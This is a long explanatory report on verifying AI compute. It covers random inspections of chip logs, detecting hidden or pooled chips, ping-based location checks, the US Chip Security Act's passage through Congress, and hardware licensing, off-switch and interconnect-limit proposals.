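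The delay would also put the Prover at a serious disadvantage, because a ten-year run on a small cluster would probably produce a model that was obsolete long before it was finished. Honest developers have lengthened their runs too, but they have added chips at the same time. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 to longer training.

The opposite plan is to use many chips briefly and hope that most of them never take a snapshot. Shavit proves that this can only help the Verifier. The total number of chip-days stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too, but they land on more chips. Compare two ways of spending 30,000 chip-days:

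- 1,000 chips for 30 days each: 95% of them take a snapshot, so about 950 chips hold evidence.
- 10,000 chips for 3 days each: only 26% take a snapshot, but that is about 2,600 chips.

For a fixed stock of chips, then, a random inspection is nearly three times as likely to find evidence of the short run.

A Prover can still benefit from training quickly, because inspectors may find the evidence only after the training is over, when someone could already have copied the model. Shavit suggests that a Verifier who wants to interrupt a run should set the threshold at a fraction of H and inspect chips continuously. That would work better against a year-long run than a ten-day one.

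### Chips missing from the list

This assumes the run uses chips the Verifier can select for inspection. Shavit does not calculate what happens if the directory is incomplete, but the same formula can be used to do so.

For the company with 100,000 listed chips and a run that needs 4,030, the Verifier's 59 inspections should give a 90% chance of detection. If the company does half of the training on unlisted chips, only 2,015 of the chips it uses can be picked for inspection. The chance that an inspection finds evidence then falls from 3.83% to 1.91%, and the chance that all 59 miss rises from 10% to 32% (0.9809^59). The table shows this case and some others. These figures extend Shavit's calculation and do not appear in the paper.

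| Share of the run's chips on the list | Listed chips in the run | Chance of detection with 59 inspections a year | Inspections a year needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,030 | 90% | 59 |
| Half | 2,015 | 68% | 119 |
| A tenth | 403 | 20% | about 600 |
| None | 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

As long as some of the run's chips are on the list, the Verifier can make up for the missing ones with more inspections. Even if only a tenth are listed, the Verifier needs 600 inspections a year, which is manageable for a company of this size. But the Verifier would have to know or guess what share was missing to choose the right number of inspections. If none of the run's chips are listed, inspectors could examine all 100,000 chips on the list every month and find nothing wrong.

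To reach this position, a Prover needs H/(aT) unlisted chips, the same number as in Step 1, regardless of how many chips exist worldwide. For the trillion-weight run, that means about 4,000 H100s for a year at full speed, or about 10,000 at 40%. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need only about 800 unlisted H100s at 40% of full speed. By comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

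To finish the trillion-weight run in three months instead of a year, a Prover would have to hide more chips, about 40,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed. Stretching out a run is therefore a good way to get by with a small hidden stock, though it is a poor way to avoid random inspections.

Chips that are on the list but exempt from logging cause the same problem, because an inspector who picks one will find no snapshot. They are easier to deal with, though, because the Verifier knows how many there are and can limit the number.

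Inspections can also correct some errors in the list by revealing that a listed chip has gone to the wrong holder. Suppose a company has secretly sold 4,000 of its 100,000 listed chips. Each inspection has a 4% chance of picking one of these chips, so 59 inspections have a 91% chance of exposing the sales. If the company has sold only 1,000, the chance falls to 45%. The company might say that the missing chips broke and that it threw them away, but Shavit would have the Verifier investigate if that happened to a large number. Inspectors cannot discover a chip that was never listed, because they have no serial number to ask for.

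### Several owners, one training run

Owners might also pool their chips. Suppose ten companies own 100,000 H100s each, and each contributes 403 to the trillion-weight run. A Verifier who audits one company with 59 inspections has only a 20% chance of detecting the run, the same as if that company had done the whole run itself and hidden nine tenths of the chips it used. Shavit worries most about this in agreements between countries, because a government could order several companies to take part.

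Shavit replies that an international Verifier should monitor all owners at once and treat their chips as a single stock. In the example, the Verifier would inspect about 600 chips a year across the ten companies and again have a 90% chance of detection. Owners would then gain nothing by pooling their chips, but the number of inspections would depend on the number of chips in the world. Detecting the trillion-weight run would take 60 inspections a year for one company with 100,000 chips and about 6,000 for a world with ten million.

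Inspectors could still check enough chips to catch large training runs. Shavit considers a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a Verifier who wants a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. That requires about 232,000 inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

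The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it assumes that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. That is about four every working day, which seems plausible if owners send their chips to a central site but much less so if inspectors have to travel. The figure also leaves out the people and computers needed to check the transcripts. Shavit suggests that companies start practising inspections with nonprofits and government bodies, partly to find out what inspections would cost.

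A developer could pool chips from different owners, without the owners colluding, by renting from several cloud companies. A Verifier who checked the directory one owner at a time might then see only part of the training run. Renting also complicates inspection because the owner named in the directory may have neither the chip nor the transcript. The Verifier would also need to know the chip's operator and user, or have the power to make the owner identify them.

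### The calculation for 2026

When Shavit wrote, the world had fewer than two million AI chips. By late 2025, the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, and that about 16 million H100-equivalents were already running. The average chip sold was therefore roughly as fast as an H100.

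The stock has grown since. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grew at that rate throughout 2026, it would reach about 52 million by the end of the year.

A training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, needs about 15,900 H100s running at full speed for a year, or about 40,000 at 40% of full speed. The following table applies Shavit's formula to a run of this size and to one at the EU's threshold, with the other settings unchanged. The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025.

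| Stock to inspect | H100-equivalents | Inspections a year for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Inspections a year for a run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used by OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 265 | 13,300 |
| World, end of 2025 | 20 million | 3,060 | 153,000 |
| World, end of 2026 (projected) | 52 million | 7,950 | 397,000 |

At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, eight inspectors could monitor the whole projected stock of chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Monitoring for a run at the EU's threshold would take about 400 inspectors, which is more than the IAEA had in 2021 but a modest number for an international agency.

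Treating all chips as H100-equivalents hides the fact that some chips are much faster than others. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A Prover who used only TPUv7s would need fewer than half as many chips, and inspectors who picked chips with equal probability would need more than twice as many inspections to find one of them. The Verifier should therefore pick chips with probability proportional to their speed, so the directory must record each chip's model as well as its owner.

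The size of the stock is also uncertain. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for particular chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The estimates also leave out smaller chip designers and do not subtract chips that have gone out of service. This hardly matters for the formula, because 50% more chips would require the Verifier to make 50% more inspections. But even an accurate total would not allow anyone to pick a particular chip and ask its owner to produce it.

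Inspectors would probably detect even a fast run at a very large data centre. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At full speed it could complete a run the size of Grok 4 in about four days. Only about a third of its chips would take a snapshot in that time, but that third would make up 2.4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The roughly 250 inspections due that month would have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one of them. This again assumes that every chip in the building is on the list.

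### How the detectable size changes over time

Inspections may get easier or harder over time, depending on what the Verifier wants to catch. Frontier training runs grow about fivefold a year, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the total stock of chips grows at the same rate as sales, the largest runs take up a growing share of it, and the number of inspections needed to catch one halves every year. The number needed to catch a run at a fixed threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, instead grows 2.5-fold a year.

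As algorithms improve, a Verifier concerned about a particular ability, such as breaking into computers, needs more inspections. If developers learn to produce the same ability with half the compute, the Verifier has to catch runs half as large, which takes twice as many inspections. Shavit accepts that the number will grow, and suggests that Verifiers could gradually tighten enforcement to cover smaller runs. He also expects the runs that worry society most to be near the frontier, and these should remain detectable with few inspections.

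That answer does not help with hidden chips, because better chips and better algorithms also reduce the number a Prover has to hide. The computing performance of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. Suppose algorithms also improved enough each year to halve the compute needed for a given ability. A Prover who would need 10,000 unlisted chips today would need about 3,100 of the newest chips a year later, and fewer than 1,000 the year after that.

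## Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can discover that a listed chip has left its owner only if it is one of the few chips they pick. A location check can cover every listed chip, every day if necessary, without anyone travelling. Its main use is enforcing export controls. For example, if a chip sold to a company in Singapore replies from Singapore, it is not in China. The check does not show what the chip is computing.

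### Timing a reply

Most proposals rely on "pings", short messages that one computer sends to another to measure how long a reply takes. Brass and Aarne worked out how this could apply to AI chips in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published in 2024. The regulator, or somebody it trusts, runs servers at known places, called landmarks. A check is remote attestation with a stopwatch. A landmark sends the chip a random number, times how long the signed reply takes, and converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be. Since the message has to go there and back,

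distance ≤ speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, and nothing travels faster. If a signal takes 8 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.008 ÷ 2 = 1,200 km away. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 800 km. If the landmark is in Singapore, either limit rules out the Chinese mainland and Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away.

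The chip's holder can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem nearer, the reply would have to travel faster than light, or the chip would have to sign a random number before receiving it. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 17 milliseconds to make the round trip.

Even when nobody is cheating, every millisecond that the chip spends signing or the message spends in a queue adds 150 km to the distance limit calculated at light speed. Internet traffic also takes detours. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart, that travelled 11,050 km through Stockholm and Munich. At fibre speed, the round trip would take at least 110 milliseconds. Light could travel about 16,600 km each way in that time, so a light-speed calculation from a landmark in New York would show only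 that the sender was within that distance, which covers most of the world.

The regulator must therefore choose which speed to assume. A limit based on fibre is tighter, but a smuggler might beat it with a radio or satellite link. A smuggler could also lease an unused private cable, which would avoid the congestion of the public internet and give faster replies than the regulator expects at that distance. Nobody can beat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but many chips that had not been smuggled would reply too slowly to prove they were nearby. After some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought this might happen in more than half of cases. Placing landmarks close to the data centres would reduce the problem.

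### Why several landmarks

One landmark limits the chip to a circle. With several, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. Brass and Aarne say such methods are usually precise to between 10 and 1,000 km, and cite algorithms with a median error under 10 km where there are many landmarks.

Those algorithms come mostly from research on cloud storage, where a customer wants to know which country holds its data and the worst the provider is likely to do is move it somewhere cheaper. A chip smuggler has more to gain from deceiving the regulator, and could shift the best estimate of the chip's position by delaying the replies to some landmarks more than others. But delays only enlarge the circles, so the true position stays inside all of them. A regulator can therefore be much surer that a chip is *not* in a given country than of exactly where it is. Brass and Aarne thought chipmakers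 should probably add the check against restricted countries as soon as possible, but that locating any chip anywhere needed more research.

Even the simpler check becomes difficult near a border. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Seoul in less than 4 milliseconds cannot be in Qingdao. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply in less than 0.67 milliseconds to rule out Kaliningrad, including the time the chip takes to sign.

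### Why not satellite positioning

Satellite positioning can be accurate to about three metres, but it relies on a device working out its own position from public radio signals and reporting it truthfully. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and one group of researchers built equipment to imitate them for about $200. Another group used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting a problem. A smuggler could use fake signals to make a chip in China report a position in Malaysia. GPS receivers also need a clear satellite signal, which is hard to get inside a data centre full of metal and radio interference.

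Locating a chip from nearby phone masts, wifi networks or its internet address has similar weaknesses. One researcher fooled such a system for less than $120. IAPS considers these methods adequate only for companies that have little to gain from cheating and much to lose if a regulator catches them.

### Proving which chip replied

A fast reply proves only that something holding the chip's secret key is nearby. If a smuggler could extract the key, an ordinary server in Singapore could sign replies on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen and pass the timing check. The method therefore depends on the security of the chip's root of trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns of a related weakness in firmware. H100s appear to have protection against returning to older firmware, but it is probably not secure enough for this purpose, so a robust system might need new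 chips.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising a chip by its physical peculiarities instead of a stored key. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and the small differences affect how they behave. A verifier could measure these differences before a chip is sold and look for the same pattern during each location check. A thief who copied the key would still lack the chip that produces the pattern. Tee and Happel re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests of a proof of concept.

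A fingerprint that works on a small sample may not work for millions of chips. Suppose there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that two chips looked alike. A test of 50 chips involves 1,225 pairs and would probably find no matches, but in a register of 20 million, each chip would resemble about 2,000 others. A smuggler would still need to own one of those others and keep it in the right place, so even an imperfect fingerprint would make cheating harder. But heat, ageing and repairs might also change a chip's behaviour, and a system that failed to recognise many legitimate chips would be of little use.

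### Knowing where the chip should be

Suppose a chip replies promptly to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur with a valid signature. The regulator would expect this if the chip's owner runs a data centre in Malaysia, but it needs explaining if the maker sold the chip to a university in Poland. To tell these cases apart, the regulator needs a record of where each chip is supposed to be. It also needs to know whom to ask when a chip is somewhere else.

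Resale makes that record hard to keep. A distributor might sell 500 chips to a cloud company, which might later sell half of them to a firm in another country. Each seller may know only its own customer. If each owner had to report its own chips, the regulator would depend on a report from the last buyer, which might be a smuggler's front company.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that a single body know every chip's intended location and check its actual one, even if the chip changes hands several times. The body could be the chip designers, a trusted third party, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.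 The body would in effect keep a directory of chips, but it would record their locations rather than their legal owners.

The timing check also depends on a list of chips, because a landmark needs a chip's public key to check its signature. Pings therefore can't be used to locate an unlisted chip, and an inspector choosing serial numbers would miss it too.

A listed chip may also fail to respond because it is broken, in storage, kept offline for security, or in a smuggler's data centre. Suppose a regulator tracks a million exported chips. Smugglers have taken 5,000, none of which respond, and 2% of the rest don't respond for ordinary reasons. Only about one in five of the roughly 25,000 unresponsive chips would be smuggled, so visiting them all would be slow and mostly pointless.

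Investigators can do better by looking for patterns. If 2,000 chips that one company bought all stop responding in the same month, investigators have good reason to visit that company. IAPS therefore expects regulators to watch groups of chips with the same buyer or shipper. A sudden change in a chip's usual reply time is another clue, although a change in the data centre's internet connection could also cause it.

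Even if a chip is in the right place, a barred company may be renting it over the internet. Only the operator's customer records or evidence about the computation would reveal this.

### CSET's assessment

CSET compared ways of checking a chip's location on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. CSET considers pings more robust than other remote location methods, inventory software, video inspections, or having owners mail chips to an inspector. Pings are also cheaper than physical inspections, and their advantage grows as companies deploy more chips.

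CSET therefore prefers a central system of pings, with inspectors following up the leads. When a chip doesn't answer a ping, that is weak evidence by itself, and an inspector can go and see whether the chip is there. But pings cannot replace the inspections that Shavit proposed, in which the inspector also reads a chip's log and looks for signs of tampering.

In 2024, Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". The system it prefers has more parts, including inspectors and a body responsible for every chip, so the 2024 estimate is a poor guide to what governments would now have to spend.

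CSET expects such a system to produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that limit their net value, and it thinks others have neglected these problems. It does not suggest that the checks could replace investigators. If governments go ahead, CSET would let companies choose and test their own methods at first. BIS could later require whichever worked best, or continue to allow several.

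### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties in the U.S. Congress have tried to require some form of location checking. In May 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House of Representatives, with seven co-sponsors including Bill Foster, a Democrat. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a version in the Senate the same month.

The House bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every export-controlled AI chip before it went abroad. Licensed exporters would have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with. Commerce would also have had to study stronger measures, including ways to check what chips were computing and to change how illegally acquired chips worked.

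The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered another version, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The table compares the three versions. Deadlines run from the day the law takes effect unless the table states otherwise.

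| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exported chips must have | Location verification | A mechanism for reliably checking whether someone has diverted the chip | The same, in line with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline for this requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Compulsory within 180 days | Commerce must require reports when a check fails, within one year | Commerce may require them, within one year |
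| Study of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | Commerce must, within two years of the study, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may, within two years of the study | Commerce may, within two years of the study |
| Record of each exported chip's location and user | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The most important change is that location verification became one option among several. Under the June amendment, any of these could satisfy the law, if Commerce chose it:

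- Periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be.
- Periodic declarations by an American company, its subsidiary, or another organisation Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for. An American company would have to certify continuous, secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal.
- Pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
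- Any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". This means a country under an American arms embargo or any other country that Commerce names.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For instance, it might accept declarations from a large American cloud provider but demand pings from a little-known reseller. This would concentrate effort where smuggling seems most likely, but its success would depend heavily on how well Commerce judged the risk.

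Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March text for allowing "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can bring missing chips back or take incriminating ones away. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, also objects to the deadlines, because the stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passed.

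The Act would not oblige Commerce to require kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Supporters often describe it as ruling them out, which slightly overstates the wording of the June amendment. Nothing in the amendment may be "construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's performance, such as a kill switch or a block on use outside a certain area, but the same clause leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that involve physical changes to the hardware, which leaves checks done in software or firmware.

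#### A partial record of chips

All three versions would let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and current user. The June amendment would let Commerce demand information for the record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. The record would come close to the directory that Shavit's inspections need. Rehman argues that it should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty.

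The record would still have large gaps. The amendment does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States, so the record could omit all the chips in Colossus 2 in Memphis. The requirements also appear to apply to a chip when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so they would do little about chips that smugglers moved before the rules took effect.

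### The argument over feasibility

The chip industry has opposed the Act. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, led to the longer deadlines. Other critics doubt the checks would work, or fear they would do harm.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the proposal does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. That objection has some force against plans that assume each chip has one owner and one address, and CSET's plan for a central body tries to deal with it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions. The evidence about silent chips suggests they cannot, because somebody has to follow up the leads. Transformer's *Chip location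 verification is the new export control battleground* points out that BIS has very few people to do this. Thousands of poor leads could overwhelm such a small staff, although better leads would help.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the required mechanisms could give attackers a way in. It was responding to the original bill, which would have had Commerce study ways to monitor a chip's work or change how it functions. The June amendment drops both subjects from the study, and Commerce does not have to require mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. A program that only signs random numbers offers attackers much less than one that can slow a chip down, but any extra code with access to a chip's keys needs careful testing.

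Some opponents compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that location checks don't decrypt anything. It adds that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A ping is far less intrusive than reading someone's messages, but the promise about data holds only if Commerce chooses not to keep the optional record of locations and users.

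CSIS suggests that foreign customers might also lose trust in American chips. Beijing objected to the plan in July 2026, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), which reported on the move to put three export-control measures into the defence bill. The Action Fund expects the opposite effect on trade, because location checks would let BIS safely approve more sales. At present, it argues, BIS can either restrict exports broadly and drive customers to Chinese chips, or allow more exports and accept more smuggling. The June amendment could also lead to more exports. Under it, Commerce would recommend looser export rules for chips with the new mechanisms, though Congress would be relying on Commerce to act on those recommendations.

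#### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has already built much of what the Act's opponents question. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the confidential computing capabilities*, the company told Reuters that it was introducing software that would let data-centre operators monitor the health and inventory of all their AI chips. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips, which came after the H100 and have better security and attestation features than earlier models.

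Nvidia's location service is voluntary, and PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes it as about as accurate as looking up a location from an internet address. An honest company could use it to keep track of its equipment, but a smuggler would not install it. To enforce export controls, regulators would need to make the checks compulsory and treat missing replies as a reason to investigate.

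According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Foster the Act's tracking requirements were technically doable. Foster co-sponsors the Act and so is not a neutral source, but the claim is easy to believe given the software Nvidia was already offering. However, "doable" may mean only that an honest customer's chips can report roughly where they are. It is harder to make the check withstand a smuggler who has the chip on a laboratory bench, which is the problem fingerprinting is meant to solve.

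Estimates of the time required differ for similar reasons. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated ping-based tracking as highly feasible but relatively imprecise and two to four years away. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* offers policymakers several methods that they could put into practice in about a year. The Act's one-year deadline looks realistic for audits, company declarations and basic pings, but it would leave little time to build a dense network of landmarks or secure the chips' keys against physical attack.

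### The defence bill in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill five days later. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) identifies these requirements as the Chip Security Act. Techkoll is a Swedish site that publishes AI-written articles under a human editor, but the identification fits the plans reported in July.

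As of 9 December 2026, the Act was not yet law. The defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee that day and then needed final votes in both chambers. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote within the week.

The bill would also close part of the gap left by location checks, which don't stop a company barred from buying AI chips from renting them abroad. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. To enforce that requirement, officials would have to know who was using the chips, which they can't learn from a ping.

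If Congress passes the bill in December with the June amendment's deadlines, Commerce will have to report on possible mechanisms by July 2027 and propose regulations by September. The basic requirement would take effect by December 2027. The study of stronger mechanisms would be due a year after that, and Commerce would have until the end of 2030 to decide whether to require them.

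## Licences, off-switches and limits on linking chips

A chip that fails a location check still works, so its holder could keep training models while investigators look for it, which might take months. Several proposals would make a chip slow down or stop unless someone with authority has recently approved its use. Another would let each chip run at full speed but limit how many other chips it can work with.

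### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a regulator issues a small signed file that allows one chip to do a set amount of work, after which the chip needs another file. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can receive the file by email and carry it to the machine on a storage device.

RAND, an American research organisation, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, both proposed the idea in January 2024. RAND's researchers were looking for ways to exempt some chips from export controls, according to their paper's subtitle, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. If nobody could use a chip without permission, the United States might allow its sale to customers it would otherwise refuse.

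RAND's scheme, as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, has three parts: the licence, a meter that tracks use, and a "throttling action" that restricts the chip when it has no valid licence. The meter could measure arithmetic operations, data transfers, energy or clock cycles (the ticks that time a chip's operations). Ansari reports that in RAND's version a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal speed, so 10,000 such chips could do only the work of 100 licensed ones.

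Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update. It counts clock cycles, because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow the time a chip spends in use. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about eight days on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The chip works through these steps:

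1. When it starts up, it looks for a stored licence. The licence must contain this chip's own ID, a higher licence number than any the chip has used before, and a signature that matches the regulator's public key.
2. If it finds no such licence, it reports an error and does no work at all.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
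4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

An owner who could overwrite the chip's record of used licences could use one licence forever. Keeping the record in tiny fuses that the chip can blow only once is safer, but Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses would need licences of at least 18 days to last five years. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because the chip loses any remaining allowance when it is switched off.

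Petrie also describes a variant that needs no such memory. Each time the chip starts, it produces a request containing a new random number. The owner forwards the request to the regulator, who signs it and sends it back. As in remote attestation, an old reply won't work. The drawback is that the chip can't start until the regulator has answered.

Longer licences mean less work for owners and regulators, but they let a smuggled chip run longer before it stops. Owners might stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could refuse to issue new licences for a chip until remote attestation showed that it had used the old ones.

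A firmware lock cannot stop a skilled attacker from tampering with the chip itself, such as the wires that carry the meter's signals. Petrie accepts this, but argues that attacks requiring expensive equipment and delicate work would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

Petrie's design has not been built. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and that a more robust version would take six. Based on Nvidia's documentation, the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features already. The software should be simpler than Nvidia's lock on cryptocurrency mining, because it does not have to distinguish between kinds of work. Ansari is more cautious and lists hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that still require research and development.

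Parts of the idea are already in commercial use. Intel On Demand lets customers buy licences that unlock extra functions on processors they already own. Nvidia licenses some of its software through a server that customers can keep disconnected from Nvidia's systems if they download the licences and upload them by hand. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the security startup Mithril Security used a security module in an Intel processor to restrict the use of an AI model, according to an article quoted by CNAS (2024). None of these systems locks an AI chip against an owner who can physically tamper with it.

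#### Region locking

A licence could also depend on where the chip is. Ansari describes an idea from Brass and Aarne called region locking, in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. A failed ping would then disable the chip automatically instead of giving investigators a lead, so mistakes would do much more harm. A chip that is where its owner says it is would still stop if it ran on a closed network, and so might the many such chips whose replies arrive too late to meet a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

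### Off-switches throughout the chip

If a single piece of firmware enforces the licence, an attacker only has to defeat it once. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into the chip, each of which checks for permission separately.

Every block has its own allowance, which is zero when the chip is switched on. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it lets through. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

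Petrie calls this a dead man's switch, after the controls that stop a train if the driver lets go. A smuggler could easily defeat a switch that needed an "off" signal by keeping the chip disconnected and shielded from radio signals.

Each block also performs a small task that the chip needs, such as sending data left or right according to the first digit of its address. An attacker who cut out the block would break that part of the chip as well. The blocks are small enough for a chip to hold a great many of them. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates of roughly four transistors each, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. The H100 has 80 billion:

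- 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors.
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of the chip.

If an attacker can disable a block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, the chance of disabling 10,000 blocks in a row without damage is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. This calculation, which is not in Petrie's paper, assumes that the attempts are independent. A flaw in the signature method would affect every block that used it, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs on each chip, including some that could resist quantum computers.

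One of the alternatives uses no cryptography. The maker stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the authoriser a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random and the authoriser must supply the bits stored there. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits and would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50. That takes roughly 2^25, or 34 million, attempts, which would take about a year if the block allows one attempt a second.

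Unlike location checks, which fail if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, the main design stores no secret on the chip. Its blocks contain only the authoriser's public key. An attacker could try to rewire the circuits with a focused ion beam, but the parts of a modern AI chip are too small for the most common ion-beam tools. Petrie is mainly concerned about a secret group with perhaps $1 billion trying to unlock 10,000 or more chips. A government that had helped to design or manufacture the chips would be much harder to defend against.

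Nobody has built a chip with these switches. They can't be added to existing chips by a software update, so they would require a new generation of hardware. Ansari also points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single protective barrier around them.

### Limits on linking chips

Large training runs need thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, so a rule could restrict the links between chips rather than the chips themselves. RAND researchers proposed a "fixed set", in which a chip could exchange data at high speed only within a pre-authorised group, called a pod, and much more slowly with other chips. The owner could still run models and train small ones, but would struggle to combine many pods into a frontier cluster.

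Ansari describes a version that began with a US Commerce Department request for comment. It would limit communication outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second, whereas an H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes a second.

A regulator could enforce such a limit in the data centre or in the chips themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that data centres could use slow cables and keep pods physically apart, while inspectors or cameras checked that nobody had rewired them. Firmware or special circuits in the chips would be harder to bypass but would take years to develop. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between components, which could limit how many chips work together and show which ones do.

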